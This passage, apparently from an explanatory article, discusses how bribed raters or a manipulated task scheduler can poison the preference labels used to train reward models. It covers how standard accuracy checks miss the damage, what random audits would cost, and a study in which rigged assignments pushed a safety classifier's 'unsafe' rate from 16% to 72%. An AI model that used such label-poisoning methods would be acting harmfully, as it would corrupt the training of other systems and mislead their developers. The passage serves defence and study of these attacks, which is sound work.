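Testing the trained reward model may not reveal the problem either. Wu found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal, while the standard accuracy measure hardly changed. That measure is how often the model scores the better answer higher, regardless of the size of the gap. In the earlier example, buying 20% of the labels cut the gap from 1.10 to 0.41 but left answer A ahead, so the accuracy score would stay the same.

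Random audits can reveal that a subject's ratings are slanted even when nobody can identify the bribed raters. For the laptop with 34 bought labels, about 22 new expert judgements would be enough to tell an honest 75% for answer A from the recorded 50%, with a 10% chance of error either way. At $5 each, they would cost $110. But the vendor doesn't know in advance which subject to check, and if the dataset covers 1,000 subjects of that size, checking them all costs $110,000, compared with the roughly $100 that the buyer spent. Checking a random tenth costs $11,000 and has a one in ten chance of including any given attacked subject. Even if all 100 audited subjects were clean, about ten would raise a false alarm, but the vendor could settle these with more expert judgements before investigating any rater.

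Random assignment makes these comparisons fairer, because a rater who gets a random sample of laptop questions can't blame an odd record on the choice of questions. It also blocks a kind of influence that involves no dishonest labels. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies what happens when the person assigning items to raters uses their past judgements to predict how they will answer. In one experiment, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot conversations. The researchers chose assignments likely to produce "unsafe" verdicts, without changing anyone's workload, the number of judgements per item or the gender mix. A model trained on the resulting labels flagged 72% of new items as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that ignored past judgements. On another split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%.

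A buyer could get a similar effect by bribing the vendor's scheduler instead of any rater. The labels would still be honest opinions, so evidence would have to come from the assignment records. In a second experiment, with ratings of hazards in road videos, the researchers made some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements, which reduced how much the scheduler could raise or lower the model's scores. A vendor that needs particular expertise can't assign every task at random across its whole workforce, but it can draw at random from qualified raters and let the developer inspect the draw.
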